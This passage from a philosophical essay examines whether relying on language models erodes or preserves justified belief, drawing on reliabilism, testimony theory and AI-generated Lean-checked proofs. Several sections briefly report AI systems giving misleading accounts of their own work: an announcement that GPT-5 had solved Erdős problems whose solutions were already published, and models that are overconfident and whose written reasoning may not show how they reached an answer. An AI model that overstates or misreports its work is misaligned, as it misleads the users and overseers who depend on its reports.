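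Psychologists have found that people understand less than they think. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and afterwards rated their understanding of those four lower. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

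*Scaffolding informed consent* reports Keil's view that people feel they know how a zipper works because they rely on others who do and mistake that shared knowledge for their own, rather than out of simple overconfidence. In support, it cites findings that people claim to know more when they learn that others in their community know the answer, or when they have access to the internet. *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* describes most of what an individual knows as shallow understanding plus a pointer to an expert. Most people, for instance, know that smoking causes lung cancer but could not say why.

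Hila's best reply is that he never requires each person to hold all the grounds for a claim. Under his standard for individuals, a person who can't reach the grounds should consistently assess how reliable her source is. The 90 beliefs that the engineers originally took on trust therefore don't count against his view, because each could be traced to a colleague who understood the matter. Taking a belief on trust is enough as long as such an expert is available. Keil's findings also give Hila some support, since engineers who mistake the model's knowledge for their own may not notice that coverage has fallen.

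But the reply narrows Hila's conclusion. Someone who keeps track of how often a model is right about train times, and trusts it accordingly, does what the fallback requires. Hila can still object to a specialist who relies on the model instead of her own thinking in the field where others depend on her, or to a user who never considers whether the model is reliable.

### Whether reflection deserves its standing

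Kornblith raises a more fundamental objection, against Sosa, that reflection does not generally make beliefs more reliable. In *On Reflection* (2012) he denied that thinking about the grounds for one's beliefs has any special standing. He complains that philosophers presume reflective beliefs are sound unless shown otherwise, but demand proof of unreflective ones. If he is right, it is unclear why a group should be worse off when it replaces reflection with an equally reliable source.

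Much of Kornblith's evidence comes from studies of how badly people identify the causes of their own beliefs and choices. Ambardekar's *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (2024) describes a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose the pair of stockings at the right-hand end of a row four times as often as the pair at the left, and then explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship. Carter and McKenna's *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge* quotes his conclusion that in many cases reflection is "an exercise in self-congratulation". According to a review of his later book, *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, he thinks reflecting sometimes improves beliefs, sometimes worsens them, and sometimes only makes people more confident. The engineer who "understood" the wind assumption may therefore have been defending a number she inherited. Unlike the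 shoppers, though, she can write down her derivation for someone else to check.

Kornblith also argued that requiring reflection leads to a regress. If a belief is justified only when the believer has a justified belief that her reasons are good, then that second belief needs a third, and so on. Hila can answer this because he lets reflection rest on perception and memory that are reliable whether or not anyone has examined them.

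Kornblith holds that someone who formed beliefs in perfectly reliable ways but never reflected would not fall short of any cognitive ideal. Carter and McKenna reply that she would lack many truths about her own beliefs, and perhaps also understanding, which some philosophers think is more than a large stock of true beliefs. Engineers with a perfect oracle would have all ten assumptions right and still not know why the bridge stands up. It is hard to deny that they would be missing something, but they could lack understanding while their beliefs were fully justified, and Hila's argument requires a loss of justification.

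Sosa's defenders, including Perrine in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, have also argued that reflective knowledge is a distinct kind of knowledge. Carter and McKenna discuss Perrine's suggestion that it takes a different skill from the knowledge people get by looking and remembering, but they side with Kornblith. Consulting other people takes skill too, so by the same argument what people learn by asking would be a third kind of knowledge. Sosa answered Kornblith's comparison by saying that a person must still weigh what she learns from others by reflecting on it. That applies to a chatbot's answer as much as to a colleague's, but it shows only that reflection is needed, not how well people do it.

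Ambardekar's reply is better suited to a theory about groups. He grants Kornblith's evidence for the sake of argument, but observes that people can correct a belief without knowing how they came by it. A detective who has no idea what first made him suspect the butler can still go through the evidence again and discover that it points to the butler's employer. People who re-examine evidence alone tend to favour what they already believe, but Ambardekar thinks they do better when others challenge them. In one experiment he cites, Trouche and colleagues showed participants their own arguments as though someone else had made them. Over half of those who did not notice this rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid.

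Ambardekar also cites results on a short test of three questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, but most people say 100. Of people who worked alone, 83 percent got at least one question wrong, while in groups of three or more nobody got any wrong. These figures come from a popular book by David McRaney, and a perfect score for every group calls for some caution. But other experiments with a harder logic puzzle also found that groups did far better than individuals. Ambardekar's point is that Kornblith's evidence concerns people who reflect alone. He does not claim that discussion is reliable in general, and he notes that it can harden people's views on religion or politics.

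In these puzzle studies, at least one member of the group saw the right answer and persuaded the others. That supports Hila, because it shows a benefit of coverage that even Kornblith should value: a member who has worked out the answer can correct the rest. If nobody has, the group must hope to assemble the answer from partial insights, which Ambardekar notes groups sometimes manage. But the reply also makes the original ten engineers look less secure. Only one person understood each assumption, so nobody else in the firm could have told her that she was wrong. To benefit from argument, a group needs at least two people who understand each assumption. Reliance on a model could do harm by reducing two to one, long before coverage falls.

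Kornblith's work supports Hila's argument on one point. Hakli tied a group's justification to its community's standards for answering challenges, and some philosophers do the same for individuals. Kornblith objects that in a community that settles disputes by asking a soothsayer, anyone who could cite the soothsayer would then be justified, however confused the soothsayer was. In Hila's global-to-local effect, a group comes to accept lower standards. If the group's own standards determined what counts as justified, its members would lose nothing by this change. Hila can call it a loss because he judges knowledge by logical consistency and fit with the evidence, regardless of what the group accepts.

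### Whether the loss would correct itself

Hila raises the last objection himself. He allows that people would have a new incentive to reason for themselves if mass reliance on models caused the supply of reliable knowledge to stagnate. He also thinks workplaces might adjust in ways that offset the harm. For example, a firm whose bridges no longer improved would pay well for an engineer who understood wind loads, and the salary would draw some students back to learning the subject themselves.

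For this to happen, people have to notice that something is wrong. In the engineers' case, the answers stay as reliable as before, so for years no bridge fails and no client complains. The lack of understanding becomes apparent only when the vans arrive, and the firm no longer has the people best placed to foresee the problem. The person who makes the effort to learn may also get only a small part of the benefit, and formal models of declining knowledge can make this difficulty precise.

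Recovery also takes time. Hila stresses that reasoning depends on a long upbringing, in which children learn to read and then spend years absorbing what earlier generations found out. He therefore wants to act before stagnation sets in, through better personal habits, guidance from institutions such as libraries, and rules for the models and their use. He does not estimate how far understanding would decline before the new incentives took hold, or how long it would take to recover. The recovery time depends heavily on how many groups lose the same knowledge at once. A firm that has lost its only specialist in metal fatigue can hire another within months if its competitors have kept theirs. If all the firms have come to rely on a model, the firm may have to wait for someone to finish a degree, which requires a university that still has someone to teach the subject.

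## The view that language models are one more reliable source among many

Few surveyors could build a satellite receiver or derive the corrections it applies to its signals, and their clients know even less about it. Surveyors and clients still have good grounds for believing the receiver when it puts a boundary two metres west of the hedge. Philosophers who regard language models as one more reliable source would say the same of the footbridge firm, provided its model is as accurate as the colleagues it replaced. On their view, the firm's beliefs are still well supported, now by the written record the model was trained on and by the people who test and correct it.

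### Reliability without understanding

The argument's first premise is that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process and the believer has no reason to doubt it. The second is that, in many fields, accepting a good model's answers is a reliable process. If both are true, many of the beliefs people get from models are justified, even if nobody involved understands the grounds for them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes this view in a footnote, saying that an AI system can yield justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it tracks truth reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says that how reliable a process must be is vague, but that well over half of the beliefs it produces must be true.

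Goldman confined the process to the believer's own mind. Computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out in 2018, also takes the machine into account. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends a version on which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone can see how it works. An algorithm is reliable in this sense if it tends to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. A good track record is only evidence of reliability, since a model that has answered two hundred easy tax questions correctly may still go wrong on a question about a trust registered abroad.

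People can find out whether a system has this tendency by looking for what *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls reliability indicators. These include whether the system properly uses scientific concepts and knowledge of the field, and how groups such as clinicians, nurses and the public come to endorse or dismiss it. A nurse who acts on the output of a fracture-detection system may know nothing about these indicators. Radiologists and software engineers collectively know about them, much as Hardwig's physicists collectively held the evidence for their result.

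The indicators also distinguish a well-tested model from Norman, the clairvoyant whose power nobody had evidence for. Goldman later explained the reaction to Norman by proposing that people keep mental lists of sources they have found reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles the unreliable sources, so Norman's belief seems unjustified even to readers who know that his power works. People may disagree about chatbots because some group them with reliable sources such as encyclopedias and others with unreliable ones such as horoscopes, and only testing can show who is right.

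### Tools and crews

Another route to the same view holds that the knower may be a person together with their tools, rather than the person alone. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. On this account, the believer is Otto together with his notebook. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) applies the theory to language models.

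The comparison with Otto is weaker than it looks. Clark and Chalmers pointed out that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He had also endorsed each entry when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this was necessary. A chatbot on a phone is as handy as a notebook, but the user has never endorsed its answer to a new question. If she trusts that answer automatically, she is doing what worries Hila. The theory therefore fits a model that searches a person's own notes better than one that gives her new information.

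Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how a navy crew works together to find its ship's position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sight landmarks and report the bearings by telephone. Another sailor writes them in a log, and a plotter draws each one as a line on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. No sailor does the whole calculation, and the chart contains the work of surveyors none of them has met. If one bearing is badly off, three lines that should nearly meet form a large triangle, and the plotter can ask for another sighting.

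Researchers call this distributed cognition. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, draw on this tradition to argue that people have always handed memory and calculation over to artefacts, and that this has often reorganised mental work without making people worse at thinking. But they add that a language model, unlike a notebook or a chart, also weighs evidence and recommends actions. They favour a division of labour in which people keep responsibility for goals and judgment, and they blame loss of skill on handing work over without one.

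If the footbridge engineers and their model form a single unit, that unit needs a boundary. Otherwise, anyone with an internet connection would know everything on the internet. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) draws the boundary around the model and the records, tools and reviewers that can affect the answer for a given task, and he calls this an arrangement. A wind-tunnel report in a locked cabinet is outside the firm's arrangement because it cannot be used to correct what the model tells the engineers.

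### Models as authorities

People defer to doctors and auditors because these experts are usually right about things their clients cannot judge. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether some AI systems deserve the same deference. He adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, which says that an authority in a field must be much better placed than the person consulting it, and that this person must correctly believe it is able and prepared to help her. Other definitions require an authority to have beliefs, and some philosophers deny that models can testify at all. Lange thinks some systems already act so plainly as authorities that this counts against definitions that exclude them. His main examples are systems that read medical scans and trade shares, and he leaves open whether language models qualify.

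If a system is an authority, one can let its verdict replace one's own reasons entirely. Linda Zagzebski defends this policy, known as preemption, for human authorities, and the case for it rests on track records. Suppose an accountant marking expenses as deductible or not is right 80 percent of the time, a model is right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 23 times, and the model will be right in 19 of those. If she always follows the model, she gets 95 right. If she settles the disagreements by tossing a coin, she gets about 87 or 88.

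Lange rejects preemption for AI and treats a system's output as a weighty reason to be combined with the user's own. One reason is that users may assume a system with a strong record has already taken account of what they know, and the system does not hesitate or show self-doubt as a struggling expert might. Another is that a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons left to examine if the diagnosis turns out badly. Users should normally defer, but they should hold back or reconsider under any of four conditions: the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, evidence shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

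Whether this improves on preemption depends on how well she picks the exceptions. In four of the 100 cases, the accountant is right and the model is wrong. If she overrules the model in two of these and wrongly overrules it in one other case, she gets 96 answers right. If she wrongly overrules it in three cases instead of one, she gets 94 right, fewer than if she had always followed the model.

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, ask what "epistemic AI agents" would have to do to earn such trust. These are systems that pursue knowledge without continuous human direction and change what people know. Such an agent must first demonstrate competence in each field where people use it. That includes telling established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, checking its sources, and keeping up with events. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should reconsider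 what it would say about the Church's positions.

They also require falsifiability, meaning that others can find out where the agent has gone wrong. On request, it should show its evidence, the tools it used and how it vetted its sources, and state what would overturn its conclusion. It should also behave as a conscientious human expert would, by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its views. Marchal and colleagues judge this by what the agent does, regardless of its inner states. They concede that models are often overconfident and that their written reasoning may not show how they reached an answer.

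They ask that the agent serve people's long-term interest in thinking for themselves, even when people want a quick answer, and that it protect the stock of evidence a society shares. Much of what they ask for lies outside the agent. Verifiable credentials and records of origin should show who produced a claim and on whose authority. People need a way to get false outputs corrected or retracted, and protected, human-vetted collections called "knowledge sanctuaries" should serve as reference points. A simple reliabilist would not require all this before calling a belief justified. The extra requirements make more sense as ways to keep a source reliable and to detect when it stops being reliable.

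### When the source fails

The reliable-source view holds in practice only if a model is reliable in the field where people use it, since accuracy about contract law does not guarantee accuracy about local planning rules. Users must also have some way to tell where the model fails. When it fails, someone who can correct it or warn others must find out.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether users can tell a reliable model from an unreliable one. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four discussions, the researchers had the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth to measure how much the students relied on the model.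 When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed consistently helpful models 67 percent of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed helpful models 38 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 48 percent, and the model's track record made no reliable difference.

This supports the reliable-source view where feedback is quick and clear. Someone who asks a model when a museum closes will find out that evening whether it was right. If she asks about the long-term effects of a supplement, she may never find out, and the results from Jones and colleagues give little reason to expect that she will sense an error. However, they chose hard questions on purpose, and a pilot group averaged 47 percent, slightly below chance, so people with real expertise might do better.

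A group needs more than feedback to users. Reynolds says an arrangement has corrective control when it can detect and repair new errors through live channels that are sufficiently independent of the answer. He compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If it comes from a calibrated laboratory test, standard samples and later checks can expose a mistake. A model working from text alone might produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in lab reports. Its training may preserve the effects of corrections people made long ago, but once training ends, a change in the sample cannot affect the answer. Running code or consulting current records gives the model a live channel, but only for errors that the code or records can reveal.

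### Experiments in which people became better informed

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 UK residents rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either an internet search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the statements again. On the topics they researched, people came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. The estimated improvement was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The trial therefore makes a large disadvantage for chatbots unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. Chatbot users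 finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to be persuasive or to agree with its user made no measurable difference. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey compared ChatGPT with Google Search and with no help in two nationally representative American surveys. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those without help and about as much as those who used Google. Both studies compare AI with ordinary search. That comparison is becoming harder to make because many search engines now show AI summaries and many chatbots search the web.

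In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher report that voters answered some questions better with a chatbot than with the document it drew on. Before the November 2024 election, they gave 1,463 California voters either the state's official guide to a ballot measure or a chatbot that answered from that guide. Chatbot users were 18 percent more accurate on questions whose answers lay deep in the guide and took 10 percent less time to answer them. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. On basic questions they did no better. A week later, without either aid, the two groups scored the same. A reliabilist need not object to this, because people may also forget most of what they read in an encyclopedia. But the lack of a lasting advantage would matter if the chatbot stopped working or if voters had to judge for themselves whether it was right.

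Correcting someone's belief is usually harder than filling a gap in their knowledge. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. In an experiment with 903 people, a conversation with a model that argued against the theory lowered the average rating by 14.6 points. The average fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

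To find out why, they varied the conversation in another experiment. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points, but a model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. Telling people beforehand that the model would try to change their minds made no clear difference. People who trusted AI less also changed their minds considerably, so deference to the model cannot be the whole explanation. These participants came away with reasons, which Hila ought to welcome, but they mostly had to take the underlying facts on trust.

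A group that adds an accurate language model to its sources still has to use it well to benefit. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a model correctly identified 90 percent of false political headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

### Which process is reliable?

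The 90 percent figure covers only false headlines, and a model could have a different success rate with true ones. This is a small instance of the generality problem, the difficulty Goldman admitted in saying how broadly to define a process. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, explains it with his belief that there is a coffee cup in front of him. He could describe the process that produced this belief as vision, as perception in a noisy room, or as thinking in general, and these are not equally reliable. Until a reliabilist says which description counts, the theory does not settle whether the belief is justified. Conee and Feldman insist that the choice follow a principle, because otherwise a reliabilist can decide first whether a belief seems justified and then pick a process to match.

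Language models make the problem worse because tasks that differ greatly in difficulty can look the same to the user. On the social network X, people can ask the chatbot Grok whether any post is true, typing the same few words under a dubious health tip as under a video of a missile strike. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* reports research suggesting that Grok may be right more often than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against trusting it on fast-moving news and images of conflict. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its trouble with such material.

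Whether a belief is justified can depend on which process we say produced it. A vet might ask a model for drug doses. Out of every 1,000 doses she might look up, 900 have stayed the same for years, and the model gets 98 percent of them right. Experts have recently revised the other 100, and it gets 68 percent of those right, so overall it is right 95 percent of the time. She asks about one of the revised doses, not knowing it has been revised, and gets a correct answer. She looks well justified if the process is "asking this model for a dose", but she may not be if it is "asking this model for a recently revised dose".

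Lyons replies that psychology already has a principled way to divide mental processes. It groups them by algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Psychologists have grounds for thinking that people recognise faces by a different procedure from other objects, but nobody thinks that people use different procedures for ukuleles and candles. Lyons adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that affect how a procedure runs, such as attention or the contrast of the image on the retina. A person who identifies a bird at dusk may follow the same procedure as at noon, but with different parameters and less reliable results. The process that matters is the procedure together with its parameters. The day of the week isn't part of that process because it affects neither.

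Lyons's theory, as it stands, judges the vet's beliefs only by what happens in her mind. She reads and accepts old and revised doses in the same way, so both beliefs are equally justified. A computational reliabilist can extend his approach to the machine and count, for instance, whether the model opened a current drug manual before it answered. The two beliefs may then differ in justification even though the vet cannot tell them apart, as externalists already accept in the case of the two cooks with identical-looking thermometers. But this difference does not help the vet decide what to trust unless the model shows her whether it used the manual. Reynolds expects access to records to help most where records are what the model lacks, so his account suggests which signs would be worth showing her.

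No reply to the generality problem has won general agreement, according to an overview in the online archive PhilArchive. Reliabilists need an answer, and so does anyone who follows Hila's advice to keep judging whether their sources deserve trust in matters outside their own field. A farmer, for example, must decide whether to judge the vet's model by all the doses it gives or only by the recently revised ones. He would face the same choice with a vet who qualified in 1990 and works from memory.

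## Whether a model's answer can carry or create justification

Some philosophers hold that a model's answer carries no justification of its own, because a model can't vouch for what it says. When a vet tells a farmer what dose to give, she gives him her word that it is right. If it is wrong, he can ask her how she arrived at it, complain to the body that licenses her, and warn his neighbours. He can't do much of this with a language model, which has no licence. These philosophers think this difference affects what the farmer may believe, as well as whom he may blame.

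### Giving one's word

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) bases its version of the argument on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that an assertion is an action that commits the speaker. Someone who says that a pipe is pure copper takes on a duty to defend the claim. She must also accept that the pipe conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and behave accordingly. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child does not grasp what the words commit a speaker to, so cannot really mean them.

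Sparrow and Flenady add to this the premise, accepted by most writers on AI ethics, that machines cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do. If only responsible agents can assert things, machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs give no one a reason for belief unless a person vouches for them. Sparrow and Flenady call this the testimony gap.

Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. In *Real and Fake Testimony*, Fricker (2023) calls the output of a satnav or ChatGPT fake testimony, because it does what its makers intend by imitating an intentional act of communication. She treats whether this changes how such outputs can spread information as a separate question, and she returned to the subject in *On the metaphysical and epistemic contrasts between human and AI testimony* (2025). According to *AI assertion*, a speaker can assert something only if its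 outputs have the function of describing things and the people who deal with it can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* says that people should stake their reputations on what they publicly assert. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* holds that an assertion or a promise always creates commitments to someone, and argues that we cannot account for a chatbot's commitments by treating it as somebody's proxy.

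Even human speakers don't need everything people expect of them. Jennifer Lackey argues that we learn from one another's words, not from one another's beliefs. The blog *sotto voce* retells her case of Bertha, whose brain injury has produced an exact mismatch between her beliefs and her statements. When Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says it is a deer. A hiker who relies on her statements will be right about the local animals. If the hiker can learn from her, a speaker doesn't have to know or believe what she says. But the case doesn't show that a speaker need not be responsible for what she says, because the hiker could still blame Bertha for lying.

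*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) takes seriously the idea that chatbots assert things, but also finds the objections weighty, and treats the result as a dilemma. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Miller and Freiman, 2018) offers an earlier compromise, using the term "quasi-testimony" for what devices produce under some conditions. It lists four differences between humans and instruments. Two now seem wrong, namely that machine assertion is never playful or imaginative, and that it follows a script and cannot easily move to a new context. It remains plausible that computers make different kinds of errors from people, and that testimony comes from a being with moral worth. Better software would not obviously remove this last difference.

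### Instruments justify beliefs without asserting anything

A baker whose thermometer reads 94 degrees has good reason to believe that her loaf is done, even though a thermometer can't give testimony. This is the obvious reply to the testimony theorists, and Brandom had already accepted part of it. He imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is there, but Brandom thinks the parrot is at most a measuring instrument. When a person says the same thing, the listener can use what he says as a premise in her own reasoning, whereas with the parrot she can use only the fact that it squawked.

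Sparrow and Flenady place AI outputs in the same class as the squawks. They think a user may form beliefs from a model's outputs if she has observed it over time and concluded that they track the facts, as long as she accepts that the responsibility is hers. Other people may also rely on the model if a suitably qualified person vouches for it because it has proved reliable, even if that person can't explain how it works. Sparrow and Flenady thereby concede most of what a reliabilist wants. The claim that a model's output gives no reason for belief then means that it gives none until a person has judged the model reliable. They think people overlook the need for this judgment because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually made it before a machine reaches its users.

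Two disagreements remain. The first is about trusting a model's say-so. Non-reductionists allow a traveller to believe a passer-by without evidence of his honesty, but the testimony gap rules out this default trust in a chatbot. DuVall (2026) examines reductionism, non-reductionism and a position between them in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, and finds that none justifies a belief that rests merely on a model's say-so. He still thinks a model can count as a credible expert under the right conditions. The second disagreement is about what a person can say when something goes wrong. If an anchor bolt fails and the engineer explains that the model gave her the figure, she has offered an excuse. To justify herself, she would have to give her reasons for relying on the model. If the figure had come from a senior colleague, he would have had to answer for it too.

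Broncano (2025), in *Aspectos epistemológicos del uso de grandes modelos en inteligencia artificial*, thinks testimony is the wrong comparison. On one theory, testimony resembles a contract in which the speaker offers her word and the hearer owes her some trust in return. Broncano argues that whatever authority a model has comes from how people selected its data, trained it and corrected it, and from feedback from its many users. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) points out that people must still choose which AI "pseudoexperts" to rely on, much as they do with human experts, and that the existing vocabulary for such choices assumes human speakers. The engineer would need much the same evidence about her model whichever vocabulary she used.

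### Plausibility in place of evaluation

The comparison with instruments works only if a model's answer depends in some way on the facts, as a thermometer's reading depends on temperature. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that it depends only on patterns in text. They divide human judgment into seven stages and claim that language models lack the human process at each one. The table applies these seven "fault lines" to a call in which a man reports chest pain to a telephone helpline.

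| Fault line | A nurse | A language model, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Hears the caller gasp between words | Starts from text |
| Parsing | Recognises a frightened man who is alone | Splits the message into pieces of text |
| Experience | Remembers earlier patients and knows how bodies work | Uses statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Wants the caller to live | Has no aims of its own |
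| Causality | Asks what could be causing the pain | Relies on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notices that she is unsure and fetches a doctor | Cannot suspend judgment and always produces an output |
| Value | Has to live with her decision | Has nothing at stake |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "Epistemia" for the resulting condition, in which plausible language replaces evaluation. The user feels that she has an answer although nobody has judged it. They say that Epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate, and that better models make it more dangerous because people find them more persuasive.

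This argument claims that users stop evaluating answers and that models have no means of testing what they produce. The first claim is close to Hila's worry, and only studies of users can settle how far it is true. The second relies on describing models as predictors of likely text, a description that best fits the first stage of training. Later stages use automatic tests to reward correctness as well as plausibility, at least in programming and mathematics.

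Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount search and other tools, which they think make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". This view is hard to maintain for a tool that can reject the model's answer. When a model submits a proof to a proof checker, gets an error and replaces the faulty step, what stays in the proof depends on whether it passes the check, not just on whether it seems plausible. The check happens outside the neural network, but human mathematicians also rely on paper, computers and colleagues to find their mistakes.

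### Finding an old proof and finding a new one

Hila denies only that models can create justification, which is a weaker claim than the testimony theorists make. A recent incident fits his view well. According to Live in the Future (2026), an OpenAI vice-president announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. The justification came from the mathematicians who had published those solutions, and the model passed it on.

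Seven months later, Bloom put his name to a paper supporting an original proof by an OpenAI model. Many more followed, and on 6 October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of new results from an internal model. These results are a fair test of Hila's claim, because his own example of justification, for belief in transfinite numbers, is a mathematical proof. If a model proves something that nobody had proved before, it had no human justification to pass on.

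### What a proof checker does

Ordinary mathematical proofs leave out steps that an expert can fill in, and experts sometimes fill them in wrongly. Lean is a programming language in which one can write a proof with nothing left out. The writer states the theorem in Lean's notation, using precise definitions of every term, and then supplies the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows, by a fixed rule, from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. It rejects the proof if any step fails, regardless of how elegant the proof is.

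A person who relies on Lean must still trust that the kernel and the computer it runs on work as intended, that the axioms are acceptable, and that nobody has added an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Mathematicians can keep these risks small because the same kernel checks a great many proofs, Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, and other people can rerun the check on their own machines.

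It is harder to check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly two. He writes in Lean that for every number *N* there are primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *N*, that differ by at most two, but he forgets to require that *p* and *q* be different. The statement is then trivially true, since one can take any prime larger than *N* and use it twice. Lean would correctly accept a short proof, and a careless reader would think that a famous problem had been solved. A number theorist would spot this mistake in seconds, but a statement about waves, which may depend on many definitions, takes much longer to check.

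People can easily skip checking that a formal statement matches the original problem. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) looked at OpenAI's October release four days after it appeared. Of its 372 results, 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Scientific American reported that Lean certification of another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, "all but guarantees its correctness". That is a fair description of the proof, as long as somebody has also read the formal statement. AI systems can now translate ordinary proofs into formal ones, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (November 2026) described as changing mathematics.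 When a model writes both the statement and the proof, reading the statement may be the only work left for a person.

### Local smoothing: a theorem before anyone understood it

The 1991 local smoothing conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case of Kakeya until 2025. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026. A Lean version of the proof was ready the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

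On 18 October, the main reason to believe the result was the record of the models that produced it. The October release suggests that this record was good but below the standard mathematicians expect of a theorem. A day later, Lean's acceptance of the proof provided a much stronger reason. Anyone who knew of it, and who had checked the formal statement, could justifiably believe the theorem without following the argument. Hardwig wanted every chain of trust to end with a person who has the evidence, but this one ended with a file that any computer running Lean could recheck. After publication, Bird could say that the mathematical community knew the theorem, because the result was available to anyone who needed it and had passed through a mechanism for keeping out errors.

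Hila could answer that nobody yet had reflective knowledge of the theorem, but a mathematician who knows how Lean works and has read the formal statement does have it. She is like Sosa's stationmaster, who has reflective knowledge of the time because she knows why her clock is reliable, and who does not need to understand how the Earth rotates. The mathematician still lacks an understanding of why waves behave as the theorem says.

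OpenAI acknowledged that this understanding was missing. It called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as shepherds and organise groups to understand the new results. Once those experts understand the results, they will have a second justification that does not depend on Lean. They will also be able to see which steps might work on other problems, which they cannot learn from a certificate.

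Another result in the October release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are difficult to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and had a model assemble two of the central claims from pieces scattered through the text. Epistemia does not seem to describe this case, because the paper was too badly written to persuade anyone by its fluency, and Aaronson was "pretty sure" of the result because of the certificate.

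### Aaronson-Ambainis: a human half and a machine half

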